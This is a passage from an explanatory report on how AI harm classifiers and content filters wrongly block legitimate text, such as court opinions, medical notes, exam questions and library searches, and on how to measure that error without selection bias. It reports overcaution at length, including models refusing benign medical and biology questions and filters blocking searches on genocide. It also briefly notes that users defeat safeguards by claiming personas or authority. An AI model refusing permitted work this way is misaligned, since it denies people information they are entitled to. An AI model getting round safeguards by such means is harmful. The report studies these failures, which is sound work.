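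Perspective's mistakes may outlast it, because AI developers used it to clean training data as well as to moderate comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to clean training data. If it removed a civil rights opinion, a model trained on the remaining data did not learn from that opinion. Researchers often used Perspective to evaluate the models too, and those evaluations were unlikely to reveal gaps that its filtering had created.

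The other three filters are open source, so anyone can still repeat that part of the experiment. Detoxify, now the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data released by Jigsaw. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. This is a problem for court records, where a judge may quote a witness's profanity without endorsing it.

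Filters still disagree with one another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for training data with three newer classifiers that check chatbot conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the newer classifiers agreed best with a simple list of banned sexual words, at 0.25 to 0.50, and only weakly with the other three filters. It is a little worrying that the closest match was a word list, which ignores context.

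### Can newer classifiers recognise a quotation?

Most tests of use and mention rely on counterspeech, in which someone quotes a hateful claim in order to reject it. Gligorić and colleagues compared older filters with the language models of 2024 on statements of this kind written by experts:

| System | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxigen | 24% | 78% |
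| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

GPT-4 did better than Toxigen and Perspective on both kinds of error, although the margins of error are wide, at 5 to 10 points for most of these figures. Its remaining mistakes were often related to quotation. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of the counterspeech that, in a separate test, it had misread as making a harmful statement rather than quoting one. It wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest. Explaining this distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

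Language models can still mistake quoted hate for hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences from 2021. Llama 3 misclassified 94 percent of the counterspeech that quoted hate, Flan-T5 85 percent and Mistral 77 percent. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services flagged too much counterspeech and missed hate that used no slurs or names of groups. The older filters had made similar errors when they flagged *Loving* and gave no clear result for *Dred Scott*.

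Stronger models seem to do much better on clear cases. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other repeats the slur but condemns it. A classifier gets credit only if it labels both correctly. The best of five simple classifiers got 82 percent of the pairs right, and a leading language model got them all right. But the model had helped write the test, so the researchers treat its perfect score as an upper limit.

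The paper's labels also pose a problem for court records. Its main example of a harmful use translates as "She was called [SLUR]", and the acceptable counterpart says that calling a woman the slur is wrong. A judge summarising the evidence would write something very like the first sentence. A classifier that followed these labels perfectly could therefore flag the judge's summary, because it reports the insult without condemning it. The language model marked two sentence patterns of this kind as borderline.

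Developers can try to fix this in the written policy, since many newer classifiers read a policy along with the text. The evidence so far is mixed. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. Reclaimed slurs are used rather than quoted, but like quoted slurs, they require the classifier to consider the speaker's intent and not just the word. The systems' agreement with annotators from those groups ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur, though its developers built it to check requests to chatbots. The audit used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

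Chance and Chang then added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But its average harm score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for hostile ones. The larger drop for reclaimed slurs suggests that the new line may have helped ShieldGemma a little in telling the two apart, but the classifier also became more lenient towards real abuse. A policy that permits quotations in court records could have the same side effect, so a developer who adds one should test it on hostile uses of the same words as well as on the judges' quotations.

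## Medical and scientific texts that are approved but hazardous

A single harm score can mix up two questions about a medical or scientific text: whether its words are offensive or upsetting, as they might be in a note about a patient who cuts herself, and whether its information helps someone do harm. Texts about anatomy, abuse, self-harm or overdose mostly raise the first question, although a page on lethal doses can raise both. Some biology and chemistry papers raise only the second, often in prose so dry that no toxicity filter would flag it.

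An institution's approval is good evidence on the first question. Doctors have to describe injuries to treat them, so flagging a clinical textbook for its wording is nearly always overreach. Approval is much weaker evidence on the second question.

### Filters on health material

Doctors write hospital notes for each other and have little reason to soften the details. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (2025) used a language model to read 1,020 real notes and find patients who had recently lived in long-term care. Safety filters for violence or self-harm blocked three of the notes (0.3 percent, Wilson interval 0.1 to 0.9 percent).

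Blocks can also cluster on particular subjects. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested whether language models playing psychiatric patients answer standard questionnaires as real people do. In the main experiments, a cloud platform's self-harm filter blocked 75 of 27,785 prompts, or 0.27 percent. But 68 of those were in one set of prompts for a depression questionnaire, more than a quarter of that set. On an eating disorder questionnaire, the filter blocked 12 to 13 percent of the prompts for each OpenAI model. Clinicians have used both questionnaires for decades. The prompts also described a simulated patient, so the questionnaires may not have caused every block.

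The same filter removed one model's answer to the question about suicidal thoughts in 78.8 percent of open-ended interviews. To find out why, the researchers tried eight ways of answering no. The filter blocked all four denials that repeated the wording of the question and passed all four that didn't name the topic. It seems to have reacted to the words "hurting myself" even though "never" came before them.

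Other flags on health material result from how a classifier's policy is written. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three classifiers on 258 conversations, five times each, and took the majority verdict. OpenAI's omni-moderation flagged 2 percent of the annotated material and Google's ShieldGemma 1 percent, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. Giving advice is part of a therapist's job, so these flags reflect a gap in the policy. Without them, Llama Guard's rate would be about 3 percent, close to the other two.

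*RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information on social media, found the same problem with Llama Guard's advice category, and also what looks like a classification error. Omni-moderation flagged as violence a question about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel. The classifier may have seen a video's transcript along with the question, so something in the video could have contributed to the flag. But a baby's kicks don't fit even OpenAI's broad definition of violence.

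In *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, a complaint on a Microsoft support forum, the developer Rota (2026) described a vaccine information bot that drew only on public health sources. Microsoft's filter passed "Are vaccines safe?" but blocked users who had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked whether it was true. Those users most needed the bot's answer, though one complaint can't show how often this happens.

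Chatbots themselves rarely refuse ordinary health questions. *HealMed* (2026) collected 400 answers to open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages from four commercial models. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44 percent, and nearly all of its refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The researchers counted only answers that explicitly declined and gave no information, so the figures exclude evasive answers. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of 610 mental health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and no other model refused any. Most of Opus 5's refusals were to questions about psychiatric medication or requests from clinicians about patient care.

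Models refuse harmless prompts more often when those prompts have harmful counterparts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on benign instructions for a care robot, as a check on their refusals of harmful ones. On average, the models refused 11.9 percent of the benign instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 percent.

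Low false-positive rates on health material can also mean that a classifier blocks too little. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), omni-moderation had almost no false positives on medical queries, but it blocked only 46 percent of the harmful ones.

### Fable 5 and the medical exams

The refusal rates above are mostly small. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger ones from tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. The table shows the results for the four text-only question sets.

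| Benchmark | Material | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA Text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| RareBench | Symptom lists from rare disease cases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of any of these sets. PubMedQA comes closest to testing on an approved corpus, because each question comes with the abstract of a biomedical paper. A fifth of the abstracts led to a refusal, although the questions required only a yes, no or maybe.

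The refusals had little to do with upsetting content. On MedQA, 92.3 percent of the refused questions came from Step 1, the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1 percent of the questions Fable 5 answered. On RareBench, the prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for likely diagnoses. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that the phrase "clinical decision support system" in the prompt was the trigger, so they tried plainer wording on the 1,115 refused cases. Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again.

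Fable 5 refused cases of rare childhood diseases most often. It refused 99.7 percent of the cases from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders, but 48.8 percent of those from a collection where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the refusals they imply total 1,011, the number in the second run. The pattern wasn't perfectly consistent, since Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases from the same collection and refused the third. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers ran each question only once per prompt.

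Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell from outside whether Anthropic's biology classifier had caused the refusals. They doubted that a classifier working as described would cause them, since Anthropic's example of dangerous content involved pathogen design. But Anthropic had announced at the June launch that Fable 5 would hand most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. In August, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately launched with "almost all biology queries blocked" and had expected many false positives. The classifier therefore probably caused the refusals, and most of them were a policy gap.

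The researchers got no answer, and their requests never reached the older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported in June that flagged prompts were either rerouted or refused, so several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5.

At launch, Anthropic said that safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions. This is compatible with a 20 percent refusal rate because the figure is averaged over all traffic, so biologists can infer very little from it about their own sessions. If only 4 percent of sessions involved biology, a classifier could interrupt every one of them and still stay below 5 percent overall.

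Anthropic addressed the cause by rewriting the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for benign uses, asking experts to comment, and retraining the classifier on new data based on those rules. If the resulting 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks applied evenly to exam questions, refusals on MedQA would fall from 17.4 to about 2.6 percent, but only rerunning the test could confirm that. Anthropic deliberately kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked.

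### Answers with the detail left out

Refusals are easy to count, but a chatbot can also answer a technical question too vaguely to be useful. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, tried to measure this with 73 harmless science and engineering questions on subjects such as the strength of steel. He wrote the questions so that a good answer to each should include numbers, though none of them asked for any. He then counted the numbers in each answer, including times, temperatures, volumes and percentages, and treated a count of zero as over-moderation.

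By this rule, ChatGPT 5.2 over-moderated more than half of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most numbers on 78 percent of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave short answers with few numbers. It was also the only one of the three to refuse outright, which it did on three questions about storing protein samples and growing ordinary bacteria.

The three refusals are good evidence of overreach, but the zeros are much weaker evidence. The prompts imitate beginners, and a model may leave out numbers when writing for a beginner. The scoring rule also ignored numbers written as words, such as "fifty percent". Richter suspected that a filter had removed information from ChatGPT's text after the model wrote it, because the accompanying pictures were often correct and more informative. However, a tendency to write short text with illustrations would produce the same result. One person wrote the questions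 and designed the scoring, and the study did not compare the answers with those of the same model without safeguards. A simple improvement would be to ask each question again and explicitly request numbers. If the numbers then appeared, moderation probably wasn't the reason they were missing the first time.

### The H5N1 papers

The institutions that approved the texts in the Fable 5 case had no doubts about them, but the people responsible for approving two influenza papers changed their minds in 2011 and 2012.

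Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's sent its paper to *Nature*.

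In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the general findings but withhold the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before and had no power to enforce it. *Science* wanted a system for giving the details to scientists who needed them before it would agree, but no such system existed. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting of mostly flu specialists concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing censored versions immediately.

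The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers, and this time it backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the revisions wouldn't immediately enable anyone to endanger the public, and it had heard new evidence that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

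Both papers would now belong in any approved corpus of peer-reviewed biology. But the label "acceptable" for one of them would rest on a vote that a third of the panel opposed, and on a benefit to agencies that track bird flu, which can use the details in a way that a chatbot's typical user can't. A developer could accept everything the board decided in March 2012 and still have a good case for blocking questions about the methods.

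The board also had only two options, since a journal either prints a method for everyone or leaves it out for everyone. The attempt to find something in between failed because there was no mechanism for it. If there had been one, the board might have kept to its first answer.

### Removing published biology from training data

Besides blocking questions, some AI developers exclude certain published papers from their models' training data. A model that has learned hazardous biology can be trained to refuse questions about it, but users sometimes find prompts that get around the refusals. If a developer releases the model's weights for anyone to download, users can also train the refusals away. Excluding the papers from training leaves much less hazardous information for users to extract.

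O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models protected by other methods, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use hazardous information provided in the prompt.

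A filter like this can be working as intended when it flags a peer-reviewed paper. The paper's reliability may even be a reason to flag it, since a model would learn more from an accurate account of a dangerous method than from a garbled one on a web forum.

Mistakes also do less harm when filtering training data than in a chatbot. If the filter wrongly removes one paper on cell biology, the model can learn the same subject from thousands of others, but if a classifier wrongly blocks a nurse's question, she gets no answer. A developer can therefore reasonably set a much lower threshold for removing training data than for blocking users' questions, as long as the mistakes are scattered. If the filter wrongly removed most of immunology, the model would learn little about the subject.

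Papers that the policy deliberately covers contaminate an approved corpus, and they could make up a large share of some journals, so it makes sense to sort a scientific corpus by subject before calculating anything. A flag rate of 5 percent would be hard to defend on cardiology journals but might be too low on virology journals. Specialists would need to read the flagged virology papers, and some that passed, before the tester could decide.

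Testers who need matched harmful and harmless requests in this field could use the FORTRESS test. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, FORTRESS covers biological weapons among other subjects and scores models on both kinds of request.

### The argument from public availability

A common objection to blocking published science is that anyone can already read it in a library. On this view, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a paper keeps the information from nobody and deprives students and researchers of a useful tool, so the developer should stop blocking such papers.

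For simple facts, this objection is convincing. A chatbot's refusal to list the symptoms of anthrax makes nobody safer, because any public health agency publishes them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described "uplift" as help towards serious harm that a malicious person couldn't have got from other sources, such as a search engine. By that definition, repeating what a search engine would find provides no uplift.

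Contrary to the objection's assumption, a chatbot can do more than repeat published text. A library may hold every piece of a method, but the pieces are scattered over hundreds of papers, some of which are wrong or out of date. Knowing which pieces matter and how they fit together is a large part of an expert's skill, and a model that collects them supplies that skill along with the facts.

Published methods are also written for trained readers, and leave out what any laboratory worker would know. If a reader misunderstands a step, a chatbot can explain it again, ask what went wrong and suggest a fix, which a paper can't do. Richter concedes that the information in one worrying answer from his tests was readily accessible, but argues that the model created uplift by putting the details together and offering to troubleshoot.

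The effort of finding and understanding specialist papers discourages most people who might misuse them. A chatbot removes much of that effort for all its users, so even a tiny increase in each person's chance of causing harm could add up to a serious risk.

How much these replies matter depends on what models can do, and the evidence on that has changed. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation had teams plan biological attacks with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, which supported the argument from availability. By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Anthropic has some interest in advertising how capable its model is, but it also blocked paying customers from using the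 model for almost all of biology because of this risk, which makes the claim easier to believe.

All three replies, though, are about the help a model gives rather than the paper itself. A user who pastes in a published article and asks for a translation already has the article and gains little from having it in another language. If the user then asks why an experiment failed, the risk changes even though the paper is the same. A classifier that scores only the paper can't distinguish the two requests.

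### Access by profession

Unlike a journal, an AI company can give different readers different answers, because it knows something about who holds each account. In June 2026, Anthropic did this by releasing one model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available to a small group of vetted organisations and had some safeguards lifted. Biologists had to wait for access, and in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. They could use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, while Fable 5.1 continued to pass such requests to other models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities through the same programme.

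OpenAI has a similar scheme. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. They may use the access only for approved purposes and must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

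The case for two thresholds follows from base rates. The odds that a request is malicious are:

odds given the request = odds among all users × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a request is how many times more often malicious users make it than legitimate users do. Suppose the ratio is 50 for some question about toxins, and one user in 100,000 is malicious. The odds that the request is malicious are about 1 to 2,000. If vetting reduces malicious users to one in 10 million, the odds for the same question fall to 1 to 200,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer could rightly block a question from the public and answer it for a vetted laboratory. With a single threshold for both groups, the developer would have to either refuse the laboratory or answer the public.

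Vetting users has to involve more than asking them who they are. *IatroBench* (2026), a set of clinical scenarios written by a physician, notes that language models are sensitive to the context a user claims, and that attackers exploit this by adopting a persona or citing an authority. A chatbot that relaxed its safeguards whenever a user claimed to be a doctor would relax them for anyone willing to lie.

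A verified profession doesn't prove good intentions either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A credential check would have let at least some people like them through. Vetting also excludes many people with honest reasons to ask, such as a student without a laboratory or a novelist writing about an epidemic. When Mythos 5.1 came out, it was available only to a set of US organisations, so a flu researcher in Rotterdam would have had to wait.

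When access to a model is tiered, a single false positive rate for the model is not very informative. There is no good reason for the public version to block health leaflets or licensing exam questions, so they are a fair test of it. Virology papers are better suited to testing the version for vetted laboratories, whose users need to discuss them.

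## Published books, library collections and selection bias

Published books are the largest approved corpus available to testers, and library books have a second approval because a librarian chose each title. But most of what people write never becomes a book, so a classifier could handle nearly every library book correctly and still block many harmless posts, letters and self-published stories.

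This problem is selection bias. More exactly, it is the false positive rate among approved acceptable texts minus the false positive rate among all acceptable texts. Suppose an institution has approved a share s of all acceptable texts. The classifier wrongly flags a share A of those and a share U of the unapproved rest. Then:

overall false positive rate = s × A + (1 − s) × U

selection bias = A − overall rate = (1 − s) × (A − U)

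The bias is zero only if the institution has approved every acceptable text or the classifier wrongly flags approved and unapproved acceptable texts at the same rate. The bias doesn't depend on the number of texts tested, so running a classifier on a million books instead of a thousand makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

In an invented example, a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable texts in standard English and 15 percent of those in dialect or heavy slang. Such texts make up 2 percent of a library's catalogue but 20 percent of all acceptable writing.

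| Per 10,000 acceptable texts | Wrong flags, standard English | Wrong flags, dialect | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library catalogue | 98 | 30 | 1.28% |
| All acceptable writing | 80 | 300 | 3.80% |

A tester who used the catalogue would report about a third of the true rate, even though every label in the test was right.

### Which way the bias runs

An approved corpus probably understates a classifier's false positive rate, because editors and librarians filter out writing that classifiers may be more likely to flag wrongly. Copy-editors often standardise spelling and grammar, and librarians rely on reviews, which self-published authors seldom get. Almost nobody publishes posts in which friends call each other by a reclaimed slur.

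That condition needs checking for each kind of text. A harm classifier is unlikely to flag self-published knitting guides, but commercial publishers sell many books about murder, which it may flag. Published books could therefore overstate the rate in some comparisons.

Auditors tend to push the estimate up by testing famous books, because a blocked classic makes a better story than a blocked gardening manual. *Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), a review of tests of web filtering software, reports that one filter blocked *Moby Dick* and Shakespeare's complete plays. These examples prove that a filter makes absurd mistakes, but searching for famous works with rude words in them will produce more flags than taking books off the shelf at random.

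Developers' choice of training data can lower the estimate again. A harm classifier has to learn from harmless examples as well as harmful ones, and books and encyclopedias are a convenient source. If the developer labelled a book as harmless during training, the classifier's passing it later shows little about how it treats unfamiliar text. The classifier may also pass new books more readily, because it may have learned that edited prose is safe.

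These biases could cancel out, but a tester has no reason to expect it.

### A filter that preferred wealthier schools

OpenAI chose training data for GPT-3 with a quality filter that used prestigious sources, including books and Wikipedia, as the model of good text and favoured web pages that resembled them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran the filter on articles from high school newspapers across the United States.

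The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school or from an urban area with wealthier, more educated residents. The researchers found that its ratings didn't track factual accuracy or literary acclaim, either of which might have justified this preference.

This result doesn't measure how often current harm classifiers overreach, because it concerns a quality filter and GPT-3 is now a very old model. But it shows how two of the biases could reinforce each other. If a developer used books as the examples of harmless text, the classifier might learn to treat writing that sounds like a book as harmless. It would then do well on library books and badly on the writing that libraries leave out, and a test on a library catalogue would miss the problem.

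### Web filters in American libraries

People argued about how to choose test material long before language models. In December 2000, President Clinton signed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which required schools and libraries to install web filters if they took federal money for internet access. Libraries and civil liberties lawyers challenged the law in court, and both sides hired experts to measure "overblocking", as overreach was then called.

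The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard undergraduate and systems administrator. *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* describes how he tested four filters, each set to block sexual material. He took most of his pages from Yahoo's web directory, which sorted sites into categories such as government and health. When a filter classified a site very differently from Yahoo, he used Google to find related sites and tested those as well. The lawyers advised him on what to include and leave out.

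Heins and colleagues describe a researcher who tested four filters on nearly 500,000 web addresses. Of these, 6,777 were blocked by at least one filter, but only 398 were blocked by all four. The blocked sites included the-strippers.com, the site of a business that strips varnish from furniture.

Those blocks come to about 1.4 percent of the list, but that isn't a false positive rate. Following Google's links from disputed sites probably led Edelman to more pages that the filters blocked, which would overstate the rate. Some of the blocks may also have been correct.

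Another of the plaintiffs' experts, Joseph Janes of the University of Washington, worked with 16 reviewers to examine a random sample of 699 blocked pages. They judged that 474 of them, or 68 percent, belonged in a library. The procedure made approval more likely, because two less experienced reviewers could accept a page on their own, but if either doubted it, a more experienced one reviewed it again. The standard was also generous. A page passed if a librarian with unlimited money and space would want it, and the reviewers were told to accept sites that were mainly commercial.

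The 68 percent is a share of the blocked pages. If that share holds for all the blocks, the four filters combined wrongly blocked about 4,600 pages, or roughly 0.9 percent of everything Edelman tested. Both percentages come from the same evidence, but the first makes overblocking seem much more serious.

The government's expert, Cory Finnell, used the logs of three public libraries to find out what patrons had really tried to visit. His results were much kinder to the filters:

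| Pages checked | Blocks examined | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Janes's sample from Edelman's list | 699 | 68% |
| Requests by patrons in Tacoma, Washington | 836 | 6% |
| Requests by patrons in Westerville, Ohio | 185 | 15% |
| Requests by patrons in Greenville, South Carolina | 1,674 | 9% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the experts chose their pages. Edelman avoided Yahoo's pornographic categories, so the filters he tested had few chances to block a page correctly. Some library patrons presumably looked for pornography, and each correct block lowered the share of blocks that were wrong.

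Finnell's method was also biased, because he counted each website once, however many of its pages patrons had requested. Geoffrey Nunberg, a researcher at Xerox and Stanford who testified for the plaintiffs, pointed out that patrons had requested many different pages on the wrongly blocked sites. By his count, more than half of the blocks in Tacoma and Westerville were wrong. Finnell acknowledged that patrons who knew about the filters might have avoided controversial sites, so his logs may have missed some of the requests most likely to be blocked.

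The trial judges concluded that all such estimates were flawed because nobody could draw a random sample of the web or of the pages library patrons were likely to visit. They still accepted that the filters had wrongly blocked at least a few thousand of Edelman's pages, and they struck the law down. The Supreme Court reversed their decision in 2003.

### What the testers learned about sampling

In 2004 Paul Resnick and colleagues published a critique of the filter studies, which Heins and colleagues summarise. Resnick's group wanted testers to sample either the sites that a particular group of people visits or a well-defined category, such as a web portal's health listings. They also faulted studies with large samples overall but too few sites of each kind.

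Their example of two filters shows why the share of wrong blocks is a poor measure of lost access. Filter A blocks 99 of 100 acceptable sites and 99 bad sites, while filter B blocks one of the same 100 acceptable sites and one bad site. Half of each filter's blocks are wrong, but A's false positive rate is 99 percent and B's is 1 percent.

The mix of sites matters even when testers use the false positive rate. In a 2001 study for the European Commission, Sylvie Brunessaux and colleagues tested ten filters on 4,449 web addresses. On average, the filters blocked 9 percent of the harmless sites, but they blocked 19 percent of the sex education sites and 22 percent of the gay and lesbian sites. The average was lower because it included news sites, search engines and children's pages, which are easy to classify correctly. The researchers could have lowered the average further by adding more news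 sites.

But they had set each filter to its strictest level, usually the one for the youngest children. Heins and colleagues object that some filters block sex education on purpose at that level. In harm-classifier terms, part of the 19 percent was a policy gap.

An Australian study from the same year shows how much a filter's setting can matter. At its "Mature Teen" setting, America Online's filter blocked about 15 percent of sex education sites and 90 percent of pornographic ones. The "Kids Only" setting allowed only sites on an approved list and blocked almost everything in every category. The researchers didn't publish their list of 895 sites or explain how they had found them, so nobody else could check whether the sample was fair.

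Later testers limited their own choice of test material. The Kaiser Family Foundation studied health sites at different filter settings, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Online Policy Group built a test from state school curricula. Education officials had chosen the curriculum topics for their own reasons, so no one could accuse the testers of picking subjects that a filter would handle badly. But testers can learn little from such a test about how filters handle subjects that schools don't teach.

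### Searches about genocide and lynching

In 2025, librarians ran into a similar problem with AI research assistants that Clarivate, a supplier of university library software, had added to its catalogue search tools. The assistants answered students' questions using scholarly sources. In March, within a week of the launch of the assistant for Clarivate's Summon search tool, librarians noticed that it returned an error for "Tulsa race massacre", the 1921 attack by a white mob on a Black neighbourhood in Oklahoma.

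Singley reports in *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question* that, in tests from March and April, the tool also failed on "Rwandan genocide", "history of genocides", "lynching in the united states", "january 6" and "covid data". Clarivate's subsidiary Ex Libris blamed its AI provider's safeguards and suggested different wording, such as "tulsa black wall street". A student would need to know a fair amount about the massacre already to think of that phrase.

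McKissock (2025), in *When AI Shadowbans Research*, traces the fault to the content filter in Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service behind the tool. A test of the language model alone would therefore have missed it. The blog post *Guardrails don’t fit with scholarship* quotes Aaron Tay, who writes about librarianship, as saying he initially suspected the model itself. A filter for violence or hate has no obvious reason to block "covid data", so some of the errors may have had another cause. Clarivate's *Guardrails for Responsible AI* describes several layers at which a block can occur, including defences against malicious instructions hidden in a query.

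Clarivate acknowledged that its filters had sometimes been over-sensitive and adjusted the settings. It says searches on genocide and civil rights history now return results, while requests for weapon-building instructions remain blocked. The company gives no error rates from before or after the change.

Librarians had approved books and articles on subjects such as genocide and lynching, but readers using the assistant couldn't reach them because the filter blocked the search. Running the filter on the books alone might not have revealed this. A better test would submit a random sample of the subject headings in a library's catalogue as searches. Genocide and lynching are both standard headings, so a large enough sample would probably have revealed the problem before any student encountered it.

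Singley chose search terms that seemed controversial, so the list of failures can't be used to calculate an error rate. Complaints would also have been unreliable evidence, since Singley expected a student who got the error message to switch topics and probably tell nobody.

### Reclaimed slurs

Approved corpora contain very little of the casual speech in which people use reclaimed slurs. Two studies from 2026 tested how automated systems handle such speech, using the same 300 posts. There were 100 posts for each of three slurs, one aimed at gay people, one at Black people and one at women.

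The first study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, April 2026), asked 21 members of those groups to label the posts. The annotators said whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first imagining that its author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't.

Perspective's scores fitted the assumption that outsiders had written the posts. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when they imagined an author from outside the group and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. For the slur against women, however, the gap was slightly smaller when they imagined a woman. Perspective also gave a very high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British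 slang for a cigarette is also a slur.

Community members disagreed with each other too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was at most 0.18 on whether and how a slur was reclaimed, and at most 0.33 on any question. The researchers think the disagreement reflects real differences in experience. For example, one trans annotator saw the slur against gay people as a word for gay men to reclaim, and did not use it.

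For the second study, Chance and Chang turned the annotators' majority votes into labels and tested eight newer systems, with the poor results already described for court records. About 59 percent of the posts were labeled reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Without those definitions, no system's agreement with the annotators on the slur against Black people was higher than 0.04, and nearly all did worse than chance.

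The 300 posts also have a selection bias. The researchers picked texts that the Detoxify filter had scored as either very toxic or not toxic, and left out those with scores in between. Another 141 texts, nearly half, came from DynaHate, a dataset whose writers tried to fool classifiers. The systems may therefore do better on ordinary posts. The annotators were also unusual, since the researchers recruited them through organisations for people who work in AI.

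Even so, the sample can't explain why WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur, including those in real tweets. A tester who ran WildGuard on library books could get a low flag rate and never discover that it flags reclaimed slurs.

### Reducing the bias

Random sampling within a catalogue takes little effort and keeps the tester from favoring famous books. The tester numbers the records, has a computer draw a sample, and publishes the list before running the classifier. Dull books must stay in the sample. The tester must also decide whether to count each title once or weight it by how often people borrow it, because blocking one bestseller affects more readers than blocking ten forgotten novels.

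Selection bias also depends on the choice of library. Some national libraries receive a copy of nearly every book published in their country, so their collections depend less on librarians' taste and avoid the gaps in a school library that has removed disputed books. They still lack the manuscripts that publishers turned down.

A tester can check for training overlap by comparing how often the classifier flags books published after the developer finished collecting training data with how often it flags older books of the same genre and style. If it flags 3 percent of the new thrillers and 1 percent of the old ones, it may have been trained on the old ones as examples of harmless text. The new thrillers might also be more violent, so human reviewers should compare a sample from each group before the tester concludes that there was overlap.

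When the approved corpus has too little of some kind of writing, the tester can weight the results. In the invented library, the separate error rates were 1 percent for standard English and 15 percent for dialect. Weighting them by their shares of all acceptable writing gives the right answer:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 15% = 3.8%

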